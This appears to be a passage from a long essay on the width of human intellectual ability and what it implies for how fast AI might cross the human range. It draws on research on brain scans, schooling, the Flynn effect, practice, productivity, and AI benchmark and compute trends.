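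Other types of scan may predict cognitive ability better. *Relationship between cognitive abilities and mental health as represented by cognitive abilities* (2025) notes that scans taken during a task, especially a memory task, predict it relatively well. But these scans partly record how well the person is coping with the task, so they are less useful for explaining why the person is good at it. *Multimodal neuroimaging data boosts the prediction of multifaceted cognition* (2025) calls the low accuracy of current predictions the field's most urgent problem.

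### What the unexplained part contains

Much of the remaining 80 or 90 percent is what researchers have failed to measure, so it cannot all be attributed to organization and algorithms, even though size and energy use have been accounted for. Some of it is noise in the tests, which no brain scan could predict, and some is noise in the scans. Some may also be hardware that scans do not show, such as the number of neurons.

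Scans are also coarse. The diffusion scans in UK Biobank have a resolution of 2 millimeters. Gray matter has around 20 billion neurons in roughly 600 milliliters, so a cube of it 2 millimeters on each side contains more than 200,000 neurons. The wiring among them could differ completely between two people whose scans look the same.

Most of the remainder must be organization in a broad sense, since everything a person learns changes the connections between neurons. But if organization includes every difference in knowledge, health and experience, step 3 is true almost by definition and is no use to an engineer. The argument requires the narrower claim that people with high scores have a better general procedure for learning and solving problems.

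The findings can be sorted by whether they suggest more hardware, better-made hardware or a different algorithm.

| Feature that goes with higher scores | Best fit | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Larger cortical area and volume | More hardware | Volume does not distinguish more neurons from larger ones |
| Longer dendrites | More hardware | They may also make a neuron faster |
| Intact white matter with few lesions | Better-made hardware | Partly reflects aging and illness |
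| Firing that stays fast under load | Better-made hardware | May be a by-product of large dendrites |
| Sparser dendrites | Better-made hardware | The sparseness could also be a result of learning |
| Close match between wiring and activity | Possibly a different algorithm | Not significant in smaller outside samples |

Even the last row is weak evidence that the brains of high scorers run a different algorithm. A photograph of a computer chip shows how its parts are connected, but not how efficiently its program sorts a list. A brain's algorithm depends on the strengths of individual connections, which none of these methods can measure.

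### Better designs or fewer faults?

Even if researchers found that people with high scores have better-organized brains, those brains might not have a better design. Grace made this point in 2015 against the argument that AI must pass quickly through the human range because human brains are so alike. She wrote that the smartest people "could be better instantiations of the same design".

Grace's analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. A slow one may have a broken fuel tank but already contain nearly all the design work of a fast one, so an afternoon of repairs could be enough. Someone building a primitive car that can't yet keep up with the slowest rocket car might wrongly conclude that a few small changes will soon make it as fast as the best, when it might need two centuries of development. Grace adds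 that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, but when AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, nobody concluded that it would soon pass living humans.

This matters for step 3 because Max H, in his version of the argument, uses differences between people as evidence that small changes to a mind's structure can bring large gains. If those changes are repairs, they bring large gains only to a mind that already has the good design, so an AI developer without that design could not get large gains from them.

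Harmful mutations are the main reason to think that faults could account for much of the variation. Every child is born with some new mutations, and a few of them do damage. Carriers have slightly fewer children, so natural selection removes the mutations, but slowly. An invented example shows where this leads:

- Each generation adds one mildly harmful mutation per person, and each mutation reduces the carrier's expected number of children by 1 percent.
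- Selection then lowers the average number of such mutations by about 1 percent per generation. The average stops changing at 100, where selection removes one mutation per person for each new one.
- By chance some people carry more and others fewer, with an SD of about 10 (the square root of 100).
- If each mutation costs half an IQ point, these mutations alone give people's scores an SD of 5 points.

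The calculation does not depend on how hard it is to design a better brain, so people would differ by the same amount whether the next improvement was easy to find or nearly impossible. Grace mentions one exception. The spread in intelligence would be evidence of how hard it is to design a slightly better brain if that difficulty were closely related to the harm from a typical mutation.

Small faults could also have large effects on difficult problems. Suppose mutations make the signals between neurons a little noisier in one person than in another, so that the first gets each step of a chain of reasoning right 97 percent of the time and the second 99 percent. They would be hard to tell apart on a single step, but the first would get all 20 steps of a longer problem right 54 percent of the time and the second 82 percent.

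*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 Slate Star Codex post by Scott Alexander, quotes a longer version of Grace's argument: breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, but adding a random piece rarely makes it better. Alexander worries that mutations don't explain why the range of human intelligence should be wide compared with the gap between humans and mice. But he also expects most harmful mutations to make a brain less efficient for its mass rather than smaller. If so, the mutation theory predicts a weak link between brain size and intelligence.

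In the example above, the average person is 50 IQ points below someone with no harmful mutations. The exact number isn't meaningful, because the effects of so many mutations might not simply add up. But if faults cause much of the variation, a brain of the existing design with no faults could perform better than any living person's.

### Differences in settings

People's brains could also differ without faults or a new design, much as artificial neural networks can differ in the settings their developers choose before training. One such setting is the learning rate, which determines how much the network changes in response to each error.

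Changing a system's learning rate can change how well it learns, even when its hardware and procedure stay the same. For example, a system might learn a single number by correcting its guess at every step by a fixed multiple of the remaining error. That multiple is the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, 35 percent of the original error is left after ten steps. With a rate of 0.2, 11 percent is left. With a rate of 2.1, the system overshoots further each time, and after ten steps the error is 2.6 times as large as at the start.

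The brain probably has many settings of this kind, such as how much a connection strengthens when two neurons fire within a few thousandths of a second of each other. Many genes could each shift such a setting slightly, and the sum of many small shifts follows a bell curve, as IQ scores do. A completely different architecture would fit that curve less well, because people would tend to fall into separate groups. If settings explain much of the variation, then step 3 is closer to the truth than Grace's analogy suggests, because changing a setting is easier than inventing a new architecture.

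However, performance usually changes very little when a setting is near its best value, and large AI models tend to tolerate small changes in their settings. Differences in settings would produce large gaps in ability only if many people's brains were far from the best values. Settings also involve trade-offs. A brain that changes quickly might learn new facts easily but overwrite old ones. People would then be good at some tasks and worse at others, but in fact people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on all the others. A setting could explain that pattern only if some of its values were better than others for nearly every task, and a mutation that moved it to a worse value would be hard to distinguish from a fault.

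### What genetic findings can decide

Jansen and colleagues identified 92 genes linked to both brain volume and intelligence, mainly involved in signals that regulate cell growth. This suggests a role for how the brain is built, though growth also affects how neurons connect. They also found that 26 percent of the genes linked to brain volume can cause a known disorder when damaged by a single severe mutation, compared with an expected 16 percent. Some genes that can badly disrupt development when they break may therefore also contribute to ordinary differences in brain size. This fits the idea of mild faults, but milder variants of the same genes could equally well act as settings.

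The two explanations make different predictions about rare mutations. Selection tends to keep seriously harmful mutations rare, so if faults matter most, rare mutations that disable genes should nearly always lower scores, and people who carry fewer of them should do better on every kind of test. If settings matter most, common variants should explain more of the differences in scores, and too much of an effect should be as bad as too little. Studies like the one by Jansen and colleagues mostly compare common variants, so they can't show which explanation is right. Common variants can be mildly harmful too, and both explanations may well be partly right.

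Even a clear answer would not show how difficult it is to improve an AI system. If most people's brains had some setting slightly wrong, engineers could use that finding to improve an AI system only if it had a similar setting that was also wrong. Developers already test different learning rates, so they have probably found many of the easy gains of that kind.

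## How much can ability change in the same brain?

A person can get far better at a task while the brain stays almost the same size and uses almost the same power. In one experiment, practice raised a student's memory for digits more than tenfold. Gains across many tests are much smaller. An extra year of school, for example, raises IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points. Most of these gains seem to be in what people know and which methods they use. There is little evidence that education or practice makes adults quicker at learning in general.

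Someone who learns a skill keeps the same genes and nearly all the same neurons, and mental effort adds less than a watt to the brain's power use, so extra tissue or power can hardly explain a large improvement. Differences between people are harder to interpret. Two people with different IQs also have different genes and probably different numbers of neurons, so better procedures are only one possible explanation for the gap.

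Learning alters the connections between neurons, so the hardware does not stay exactly the same. But those connections are part of the organization that, according to step 3 of the argument, accounts for differences in ability.

### Knowing more and learning faster

Most people asked to square 97 would multiply it out digit by digit. A quicker way is to multiply 94 by 100 (the numbers 3 below and 3 above 97) and add the square of 3, which gives 9,409. Someone who learns this method in five minutes becomes much better at squaring numbers near 100, but probably no quicker at learning the next method.

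A method learned for a test is acquired content (knowledge and procedures a person already has), not a gain in learning ability. To test learning ability directly, researchers would have to teach people something new and measure how long they take to learn it. They more often check whether a gain spreads to tests people haven't practiced, which is weaker evidence because a method learned for one test can also help with a similar one.

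### An extra year of school

People with more schooling have higher IQs, partly because children with high scores tend to stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets, with 615,812 people in total, from studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling from this selection. The studies used three designs:

| Design | People | Average age at final test | IQ points per extra year |
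|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for an earlier test score | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 |
| Changes in compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 |
| Cutoff dates for starting school | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 |

The first design compares people who had the same score as children but went on to different amounts of education. The second uses changes in compulsory schooling laws. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, but some areas did so earlier than others. By comparing areas, researchers estimated that each added year of schooling raised young men's scores at about age 19 by 3.7 points. The third design compares children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling.

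The cutoff studies probably overstate the lasting benefit. Nearly half of their tests covered material that schools teach directly, such as arithmetic, and the gain on the other tests was 3.8 points. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no cutoff study that followed the children into adulthood.

The 1.2 figure may also be too high, because childhood test scores contain errors. Suppose two children both score 110, and only one later goes to university. That child was probably the more able of the two and had bad luck on the test. The difference between them as adults will then look like an effect of university. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability*, corrected for this in one of the British data sets and found a gain of only 0.4 points per year of higher education. The adult test in that data set measured only numeracy, so the result may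 not apply to IQ as a whole.

Changes in schooling laws give the best evidence that extra schooling has a lasting effect, since the gain was no smaller at age 71 than at 18. One correction for publication bias lowers the estimated gain from 2.1 IQ points per extra year to 1.4, although unpublished studies found larger gains than published ones. The estimate applies only to people who would otherwise have left school early. It also can't simply be multiplied by 10 for ten extra years, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up.

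### Does schooling raise g?

IQ can rise without a rise in g. If school improves someone's vocabulary and memory for stories, their total score goes up even if every other ability stays the same. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not determine whether schooling raises g, because most of the studies they analyzed reported results for separate tests.

In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11, and gave them ten tests at about 70. Of the three statistical models they compared, the one that fitted best had education raising only individual skills, not g. In the other two, education raised either g alone, which then raised every test score, or g and some individual skills. Education was linked to scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering stories,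 but not to the other three, which involved holding and rearranging items in short-term memory.

However, the other two models fitted almost as well. The participants had left school about half a century before the final tests, so a general benefit could have faded by then.

*The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth, 2012) compared 18-year-old Swedish men who had had different numbers of school days when they took compulsory tests for military service. The military assigned test dates almost at random among men with the same birthday, home area and expected year of graduation. Ten extra school days raised scores by 1.1 percent of a standard deviation on a test of synonyms and 0.8 percent on one of technical comprehension, or about 3 and 2 IQ points over a 180-day school year. Scores on logic and spatial puzzles did not rise with extra school days.

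The first two tests measure what psychologists call crystallized intelligence, which relies on knowledge, while the puzzles measure fluid intelligence, which relies on reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The Swedish result suggests that late schooling adds knowledge without improving general reasoning.

Younger children may benefit more broadly. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found that schooling raised fluid intelligence and working memory, as well as crystallized intelligence, in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. *School changes minds* (2026) combined studies of children aged 4 to 9 and found a gain of 0.24 SDs in executive functions, which include working memory, resisting impulses and switching between rules. School gives children a lot of practice at these skills. Massachusetts, for example, requires 900 hours of structured learning a year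 (Petrova, 2025, *Formal schooling boosts executive functions beyond natural maturation*).

These findings are the best sign that schooling affects learning ability, since a child who can pay attention and remember instructions should find other things easier to learn. But they do not prove it, because school can also raise fluid scores by teaching better strategies and test-taking skills, which are acquired content (*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*).

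### Does an extra year of school change the brain?

In 1972, Britain raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16. Judd, Kievit and Lerch (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, compared brain measurements taken about 46 years later from UK Biobank volunteers born just before and just after the cutoff for the new rule. They found no difference in the area or thickness of the cortex, brain volume, or the condition of the white matter.

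They call this strong evidence that the extra year had no lasting effect on these measures, but the study could easily have missed an effect. Only about 10 percent of the volunteers would have left at 15 without the new rule. If the extra year had enlarged some part of the brain by half an SD in those people, the average for everyone born after the cutoff would have risen by only 0.05 SDs, which is too little to detect reliably even with the roughly 5,000 people in a typical analysis.

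Other studies have found changes in brain structure soon after people learned to juggle or trained their memory. Judd and colleagues suggest that the cortex may expand while someone learns a skill and shrink back within months, leaving permanent changes too small for an MRI scan to detect. If so, someone who has learned a great deal may end up with no more brain tissue than before.

### The Flynn effect

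Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade over the past century, according to two large meta-analyses that *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Test makers reset the average to 100 with each new edition, which obscures the rise. Researchers detect it by giving the same test to successive generations, or by giving the same people both an old edition and a new one, on which they score lower.

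A rise of 3 points a decade adds up to 30 points, or two SDs, over a century. This compares different people, so it holds the brain less constant than the schooling studies do, but genes change far too slowly to explain the rise. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) used the military test scores of Norwegian men born from 1962 to 1991. Scores rose and then fell, and both trends also appeared between brothers in the same family, so something that changed from one brother's childhood to the next must have caused them.

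As with schooling, researchers disagree about whether g has risen. If it had, and nothing else had changed, scores should have risen most on the tests most closely tied to g. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,187 American children who took one or more of three editions of the same IQ test between 1957 and 1999. Nonverbal scores rose more than their link to g would predict, and verbal scores rose less. Such uneven gains don't rule out some rise in g, although some critics call them "hollow". Earlier studies of the question contradict each other.

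Longer schooling, one proposed cause of the rise in scores, does not closely match the pattern of gains. Fluid scores have generally risen more than crystallized ones, but extra school days in Sweden raised only crystallized scores.

The trend has since reversed in several European countries. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* describes a sharp fall in Norwegian conscripts' arithmetic and vocabulary scores from the mid-1990s. One suggested explanation is that people now calculate with digital devices and that the vocabulary test contains outdated words. Changes in how well the tests measure intelligence could also explain the fall. If either explanation is right, people may have lost particular skills without becoming any slower to learn.

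### Did larger brains raise the scores?

Better nutrition and health could have caused part of the Flynn effect by making brains larger. *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants* (DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues, 2024) reports brain scans of 3,226 people from a long-running health study in Massachusetts. After adjustment for age and sex, the volume inside the skull averaged 1,234 milliliters in people born in the 1930s and 1,321 in those born in the 1970s, an increase of about 7 percent. Most of the increase remained after adjustment for height.

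The researchers did not compare these volumes with IQ, but studies relating brain size to IQ allow an estimate of the effect. At the UK Biobank rate of 37 IQ points per doubling of brain volume, 7 percent more volume would add 3.6 points. At the rate found among siblings, 24 points per doubling, it would add 2.4. If IQ rose by 3 points a decade, it rose by 12 points over the same 40 years. Larger brains would therefore explain at most about a third of the rise, and less if the extra volume was mainly white matter. White matter grew by about 8 percent, while the gray matter of the cortex grew by only about 2 percent, and that increase could be due to chance.

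The timing also suggests that physical growth was not the main cause. *Secular trends in physical growth, biological maturation, and intelligence* (Eichelberger, Chaouch and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of Swedish conscripts in which test scores kept rising after 1980, when height had stopped increasing. In Norway, height rose mostly among taller men, while IQ rose mostly among men with low scores. The paper's own study of 236 Swiss children born from 1978 to 1993 found no significant trend in head circumference, although later-born children had higher IQs at age 4 and lower IQs at 9 and 14. The sample was small, and the children took a different test at 4.

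Better nutrition could still have improved brains without enlarging them. *Back to the pre-industrial age?* notes that shortages of iodine and iron in early childhood can impair mental development. Infections may matter too, since *Why did children grow so well at hard times?* reports that children's heads were larger when infant mortality was lower during their growth spurt. Better health in childhood could raise learning ability itself, unlike most of what people learn at school.

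### What practice changes

Around 1980, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase trained Steve Faloon, a student with an ordinary memory, to repeat strings of random digits. At first he could repeat about 7. After about 230 hours of practice over 20 months, he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a fast time for the mile. When the researchers tested him with letters instead, he could repeat only about 6.

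Chess skill is similar. A master who sees a position from a real game for five seconds can put most of the pieces back from memory, while a novice can place only a few. When the pieces are arranged at random, the master does only slightly better than the novice. Years of play have taught the master thousands of patterns but have done little to improve the master's memory in general.

The student's training gives more direct evidence than any IQ difference that learned procedures can greatly improve performance. His score rose more than tenfold in the same brain, and the method that produced the gain is known. When two people differ in IQ, nobody knows which procedure one has and the other lacks. The researchers did not measure his brain's energy use, but an increase in it could not plausibly explain a tenfold gain.

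Ericsson later argued that differences between experts come largely from deliberate practice, meaning exercises designed to improve particular aspects of performance. *Facing facts about deliberate practice* (Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues, 2014) found that deliberate practice explained only about a third of the variance in performance in chess and in music, after allowing for measurement error.

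The answer depends partly on what counts as practice. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* argues that a meta-analysis of 88 studies defined practice too loosely. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* reports that when Ericsson and a colleague reanalyzed those studies with stricter criteria, practice explained over 50 percent of the variance after correction for measurement error. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* reviews the competing meta-analyses and concludes that practice is important but usually explains less than half of the variance.

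Even the lower figure, a third, is a share of the variance in skill between players, not of any one master's skill. Among players who have all practiced a great deal, practice explains little of the variance, even though none of them could play well without it. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* reports that the amount of practice does not reliably separate elite athletes from each other, possibly for this reason. Differences in learning ability could explain some of the remaining variance, but so could better teachers, an earlier start and luck. Some of the correlation may also arise because people who improve quickly enjoy practicing more.

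Attempts to train learning ability itself have mostly disappointed. Ritchie and colleagues cite a review of working memory training, which improved performance on the trained tasks and similar ones but not on reasoning or arithmetic. These results bear on Max H's version of the argument, in which small changes to a mind's structure, learning algorithms or curriculum can bring large gains. The gains from schooling and practice support the part about curriculum. They are much weaker evidence about learning algorithms, because the student who memorized 79 digits presumably learned in the same way after his training as before it.

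## How large are the gaps between people in absolute terms?

The size of the gaps depends on the measure. On simple tasks with a natural unit, such as sorting cards, the best performer in a thousand does about two or three times as well as the worst. In research, the most productive people publish ten or more times as much as many of their colleagues. IQ can't show whether the range is wide or narrow, because it only ranks people. Another measure is how much compute AI systems need to cross the human range. Their exam results have risen by very roughly one human standard deviation for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so going from a weak human performance to an excellent one may take a 10,000-fold increase or more.

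### Why IQ cannot show the width of the range

An IQ of 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70, because the mean of 100 and the SD of 15 are conventions. If psychologists had chosen a mean of 500 and an SD of 100, people with those IQs would score 767 and 300, and the first would seem to have 2.6 times as much intelligence as the second.

IQ scores also don't show how far apart people are in absolute terms. Suppose the average person in each of two towns solves 100 puzzles an hour, with an SD of 5 puzzles in the first town and 40 in the second. Each town makes its own IQ scale. In the first town, someone with an IQ of 130 solves 110 puzzles an hour and someone with an IQ of 70 solves 90. In the second, people with those scores solve 180 and 20. The two towns have identical IQ distributions, even though the gap in puzzles solved is eight times as large in the second.

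### Measures with real units

In 1935 David Wechsler, the psychologist behind some of the best-known IQ tests, reviewed about ninety studies of human traits and abilities. For each trait, he took the values for the 2nd and the 999th person in every thousand and divided the higher by the lower. William Stephenson listed some of these ratios, and added a counterexample of his own, in a review with the same title as Wechsler's book, *The Range of Human Capacities*. The last row of the table comes from *The range of human intelligence*, an article by AI Impacts, the research project Grace writes for.

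| Measure | High value divided by low value |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| High jump | 2.0 |
| Card sorting | 2.5 |
| Learning on a substitution test | 3.8 |
| Problems solved in a two-hour entrance test (Stephenson's example) | 8 |
| Output of top researchers and the least productive in the same laboratory | often 10 or more |

The gap between people in memory span is among the smaller ones. *Exploring the role of serial dependence in visual time perception* gives typical spans of five to nine items, depending partly on the material, and four to seven for a sequence of positions.

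Wechsler concluded that people differ less than they usually think. Stephenson replied that the size of the difference depends on the unit. In the entrance test at University College London, low scorers solved about 25 problems an hour and high scorers about 200. A longer test would widen the difference in problems solved, as Stephenson thought, but the ratio would stay at about 8 if each person kept working at the same speed.

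The difficulty of the problems matters more. AI Impacts mentions a Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. The ratio of those scores is infinite, but the same students would hardly differ on a test of simple addition. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer makes a more basic objection in Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, where he disagrees with Wechsler's treatment of intelligence as a capacity in the sense of a volume, like the amount of air a person's lungs can hold.

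Chess ratings have a unit but no true zero. In the Elo system, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500 and the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. The gap between the average player and Carlsen is therefore about twice the gap between the beginner and the average player. Expressed as odds, however, the two gaps are about 2,900 to 1 and 56 to 1, so the first seems about fifty times as large as the second.

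The choice of scale can reverse a comparison with other animals. In *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter cites a 1960s experiment in which monkeys, chimpanzees and people learned to pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human group 138. Measured in trials, the gap between the monkeys and the children (710) is slightly larger than the gap between the two human groups (622). Measured as a ratio, the gap between the human groups is larger, because the best group learned five and a half times as fast as the children, who learned about twice as fast as the monkeys. This is one of the few comparisons of learning speed instead of acquired skill, but much of the gap between the two human groups presumably reflects age.

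### How small advantages multiply

A large gap in output does not require an equally large gap in ability. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley studied how many papers and patents researchers produced. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* describes his finding that most produced few and a small number produced a great many.

Shockley suggested that a paper must clear eight hurdles. The researcher has to find a good problem, work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write well, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with the changes a journal asks for. Failure at any one of them means no paper, so the chances multiply:

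- If a researcher clears each hurdle half the time, 0.5⁸, or 1 project in 256, becomes a paper.
- If a colleague is 50 percent better at every hurdle and clears each one three quarters of the time, 0.75⁸, or 1 project in 10, becomes a paper.
- The colleague publishes 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much.

If the colleague were only 10 percent better at every hurdle, they would still publish twice as much. But a single weakness can greatly reduce output. Someone who is 50 percent better than average at seven hurdles but only a tenth as good at the eighth would publish just 1.7 times as much as the average researcher.

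A commenter on the Shockley article calculates that if the eight skills were unrelated, only 0.4 percent of people would be even slightly above average at all of them. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If the same is true of some of these skills, more researchers will be good at all eight or bad at all eight, and output will be more unequal. *Giftedness and genius* similarly treats exceptional achievement as the product of several normally distributed traits.

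Other commenters offer the Matthew effect as an alternative to the multiplication explanation. Researchers who win early recognition get more money and better collaborators, and so produce still more. Collaboration can also make up for a weakness, since a poor writer can work with a good one. Multiplication and the Matthew effect can both produce a few very high values, so the shape of the distribution gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) found in an informal review of the research that even identifying the shape is difficult.

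For step 2, this means a 26-fold gap in papers could come from a much smaller gap in the underlying skills. It also somewhat supports Max H's claim that small changes to a mind can bring large gains, at least for work with many steps. But *Leaky Pipelines*, an article on such multi-step processes, says that when several stages improve, the remaining ones become a severe bottleneck. An AI that had ideas ten times as fast would not finish ten times as many projects if each still had to wait for a slow experiment.

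### Millidge's puzzle

AI models improve slowly as they grow. A model's loss, which measures its errors, tends to follow a power law, falling by about the same percentage with each tenfold increase in size. If that percentage were 15, a model 25 percent larger than another would have a loss only 1.6 percent lower. A very large healthy brain is also about 25 percent larger than the average one.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge found this hard to reconcile with the differences between people. If brains follow a similar curve, people should be nearly equal in ability, since healthy brains differ less than twofold in volume. Yet Millidge thinks people with IQs three SDs above average make the vast majority of intellectual advances, while people three SDs below average struggle with simple intellectual tasks.

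The differences may look large only because people pay attention to the tasks that divide them. Intelligence tests for adults leave out tasks that everyone would pass, such as recognizing a chair, and problems that no human could ever solve. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the human range made a similar objection to the argument that the range must be wide because the average person could not have discovered general relativity. The commenter argued that such feats are by definition at the top of human ability, so most people would be incapable of them however narrow the range was. Millidge thinks people's selective attention explains only part of the puzzle, because the ability to invent new technology matters whether or not people notice it.

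Another answer is that a tiny drop in loss can make many more tasks possible. If a thousand useful tasks all become possible as the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.97, then of two people 1.5 percent apart, one could do all of them and the other none. This would also explain how a brain 25 percent larger could go with an IQ about 12 points higher, as the UK Biobank slope suggests, while its loss was only 1.6 percent lower. IQ ranks people, so 12 points could correspond to a very small difference in errors. Nobody can measure a brain's loss, so there is no direct way to test this answer.

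The third answer is that brains differ in more than size, for example in harmful mutations, noise or the arrangement of their connections. Factors other than size must matter, since brain volume explains only about 8 percent of the variance in g. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the mathematician John von Neumann, who was far more than twice as scientifically productive as an average person of his time but apparently did not need a brain twice as large. Millidge favors a combination of the second and third answers, with a small contribution from the first.

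### A narrow band or a wide one?

In *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky depicts the gap between people as small. His scale of intelligence places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end, with the two humans almost touching and a long empty line to their right. He thinks the two men's brains differ only by "engine tweaks". When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

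Scott Alexander sketched an alternative on Slate Star Codex in which the human range is wide. On his imaginary IQ scale for all animals, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far ahead of the chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies between the village idiot and Einstein, so an AI improving at a steady pace would spend most of its time in the human range.

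Yudkowsky's picture measures differences in design and Alexander's measures performance, so the two do not directly contradict each other. Forecasting depends on a third quantity, the effort needed to build a machine at each level. That effort could be small because the designs are alike, or large because the last improvements are hard to find.

### How long AI took to cross the range

AI Impacts has estimated how long computers took to pass through the human range in Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020) and StarCraft (*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). It has also made estimates for draughts (checkers) and image classification (AI Impacts, 2020).

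| Task | Part of the human range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Classifying images | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

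Chess programs crossed the human range between 1957, when one played at a rating of about 800, and 2006, when one reached 2902 and passed Garry Kasparov's 2851. (Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, but winning a match does not require a higher rating.) The 800 figure comes from a graph without clear sources. On these numbers, programs gained about 43 points a year within the human range and 47 a year in the 14 years after it, so the top of human ability does not seem to have been a special barrier. The first program that could play a complete game was already about as good as a beginner.

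These histories are evidence against the idea that AI must jump from average to genius almost immediately. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, argued that if a general AI combined many narrow skills, each improving gradually at a different time, it would probably not cross the range much faster.

But a commenter on Grace's post pointed out that chess may exaggerate the range, because champions have practiced for years. If everyone had the same training, the range might be much narrower. Alexander adds that human brains did not evolve to play chess, so even an average person may use only a little of the brain's power for it. He doubts that this is the whole explanation, because when he wrote in 2017, self-driving cars had also remained for some time between the worst and best human drivers. Driving relies on vision and movement, which the brain does well.

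More recent AI has improved faster. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* compares AI systems with students in American school mathematics contests and estimates how rare an equally good student would be. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 did well enough to qualify for a national contest, as about 1 student in 600 does. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in July 2026 systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores, which the article estimates about 1 American in 8 million would get. It converts these rarities to a "math IQ" of 144 for qualifying and 177 for a perfect score.

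So AI gained 33 points, or 2.2 SDs, in about two years. The conversion exaggerates how rare the ability is, because most students never train for these contests, and it covers only the top of the range. It still suggests that AI's slow progress in board games is a poor guide to how quickly current AI improves.

### One SD for every tenfold increase in compute

Effective compute is a better unit for measuring the gaps between people than years of AI progress, because a field with more money and faster chips can make the same progress sooner. Redwood Research estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI's ability by about 1.2 human standard deviations (SDs), and also allows more copies of the AI and somewhat higher speed. It describes the figure as "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

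The estimate rests mainly on two older models, GPT-3.5 from 2022 and GPT-4 from 2023. Redwood Research converted their exam percentiles to SDs, so moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th counts as one SD. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 by 1.2 SDs on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, and 1.9 on AP calculus. These gaps average 1.2 SDs. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, which implies a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase.

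It found a similar pattern in three later OpenAI models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, released in 2024 and 2025. Each was about one SD better than the one before in competitive programming and on a mathematics contest. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, but the difference in compute between o1-preview and o1 is a guess.

An exam percentile compares a model only with the people who chose to take the exam. Law school applicants probably vary less in ability than the whole population, so a gain of one SD among them is a smaller improvement than one SD in the whole population. Scores near the top of a test instead understate improvement, because a model that already answers almost every question correctly has little room to score higher.

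Newer results allow a rough check. Redwood Research estimates that effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year, or 225-fold in two years. If that applies to the systems on the mathematics ladder, their gain of 2.2 SDs is a little under one SD per tenfold increase in effective compute. On a test of virology problems, AI rose from the 43rd percentile among experts in 2023 to the 94th in April 2025. That is a gain of 1.7 SDs in about two years, or 0.7 SDs per tenfold increase at the same growth rate.

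Estimates from games are less consistent. Grace estimates that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware and that one SD among human players is roughly 300 points. At that rate, ten times the hardware would add only 0.3 to 0.7 SDs without better software. Redwood Research gets about 4 SDs from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of training, it went from roughly the thousandth-best human level to somewhat better than the best human. Redwood Research acknowledges that comparing two moments in a single training run can make progress look faster than it is. Its calculation from the link between brain size and IQ, 2 to 6 SDs, was also higher than the chess estimate.

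If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.2 SDs, moving from two SDs below the human average to three above would take about 15,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew 15-fold each year, this would take three and a half years, which is much longer than a sudden leap but far shorter than the decades it took in chess. Physical compute need not grow 15,000-fold, because better algorithms keep reducing how much a given result requires.

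### People and AI on one scale

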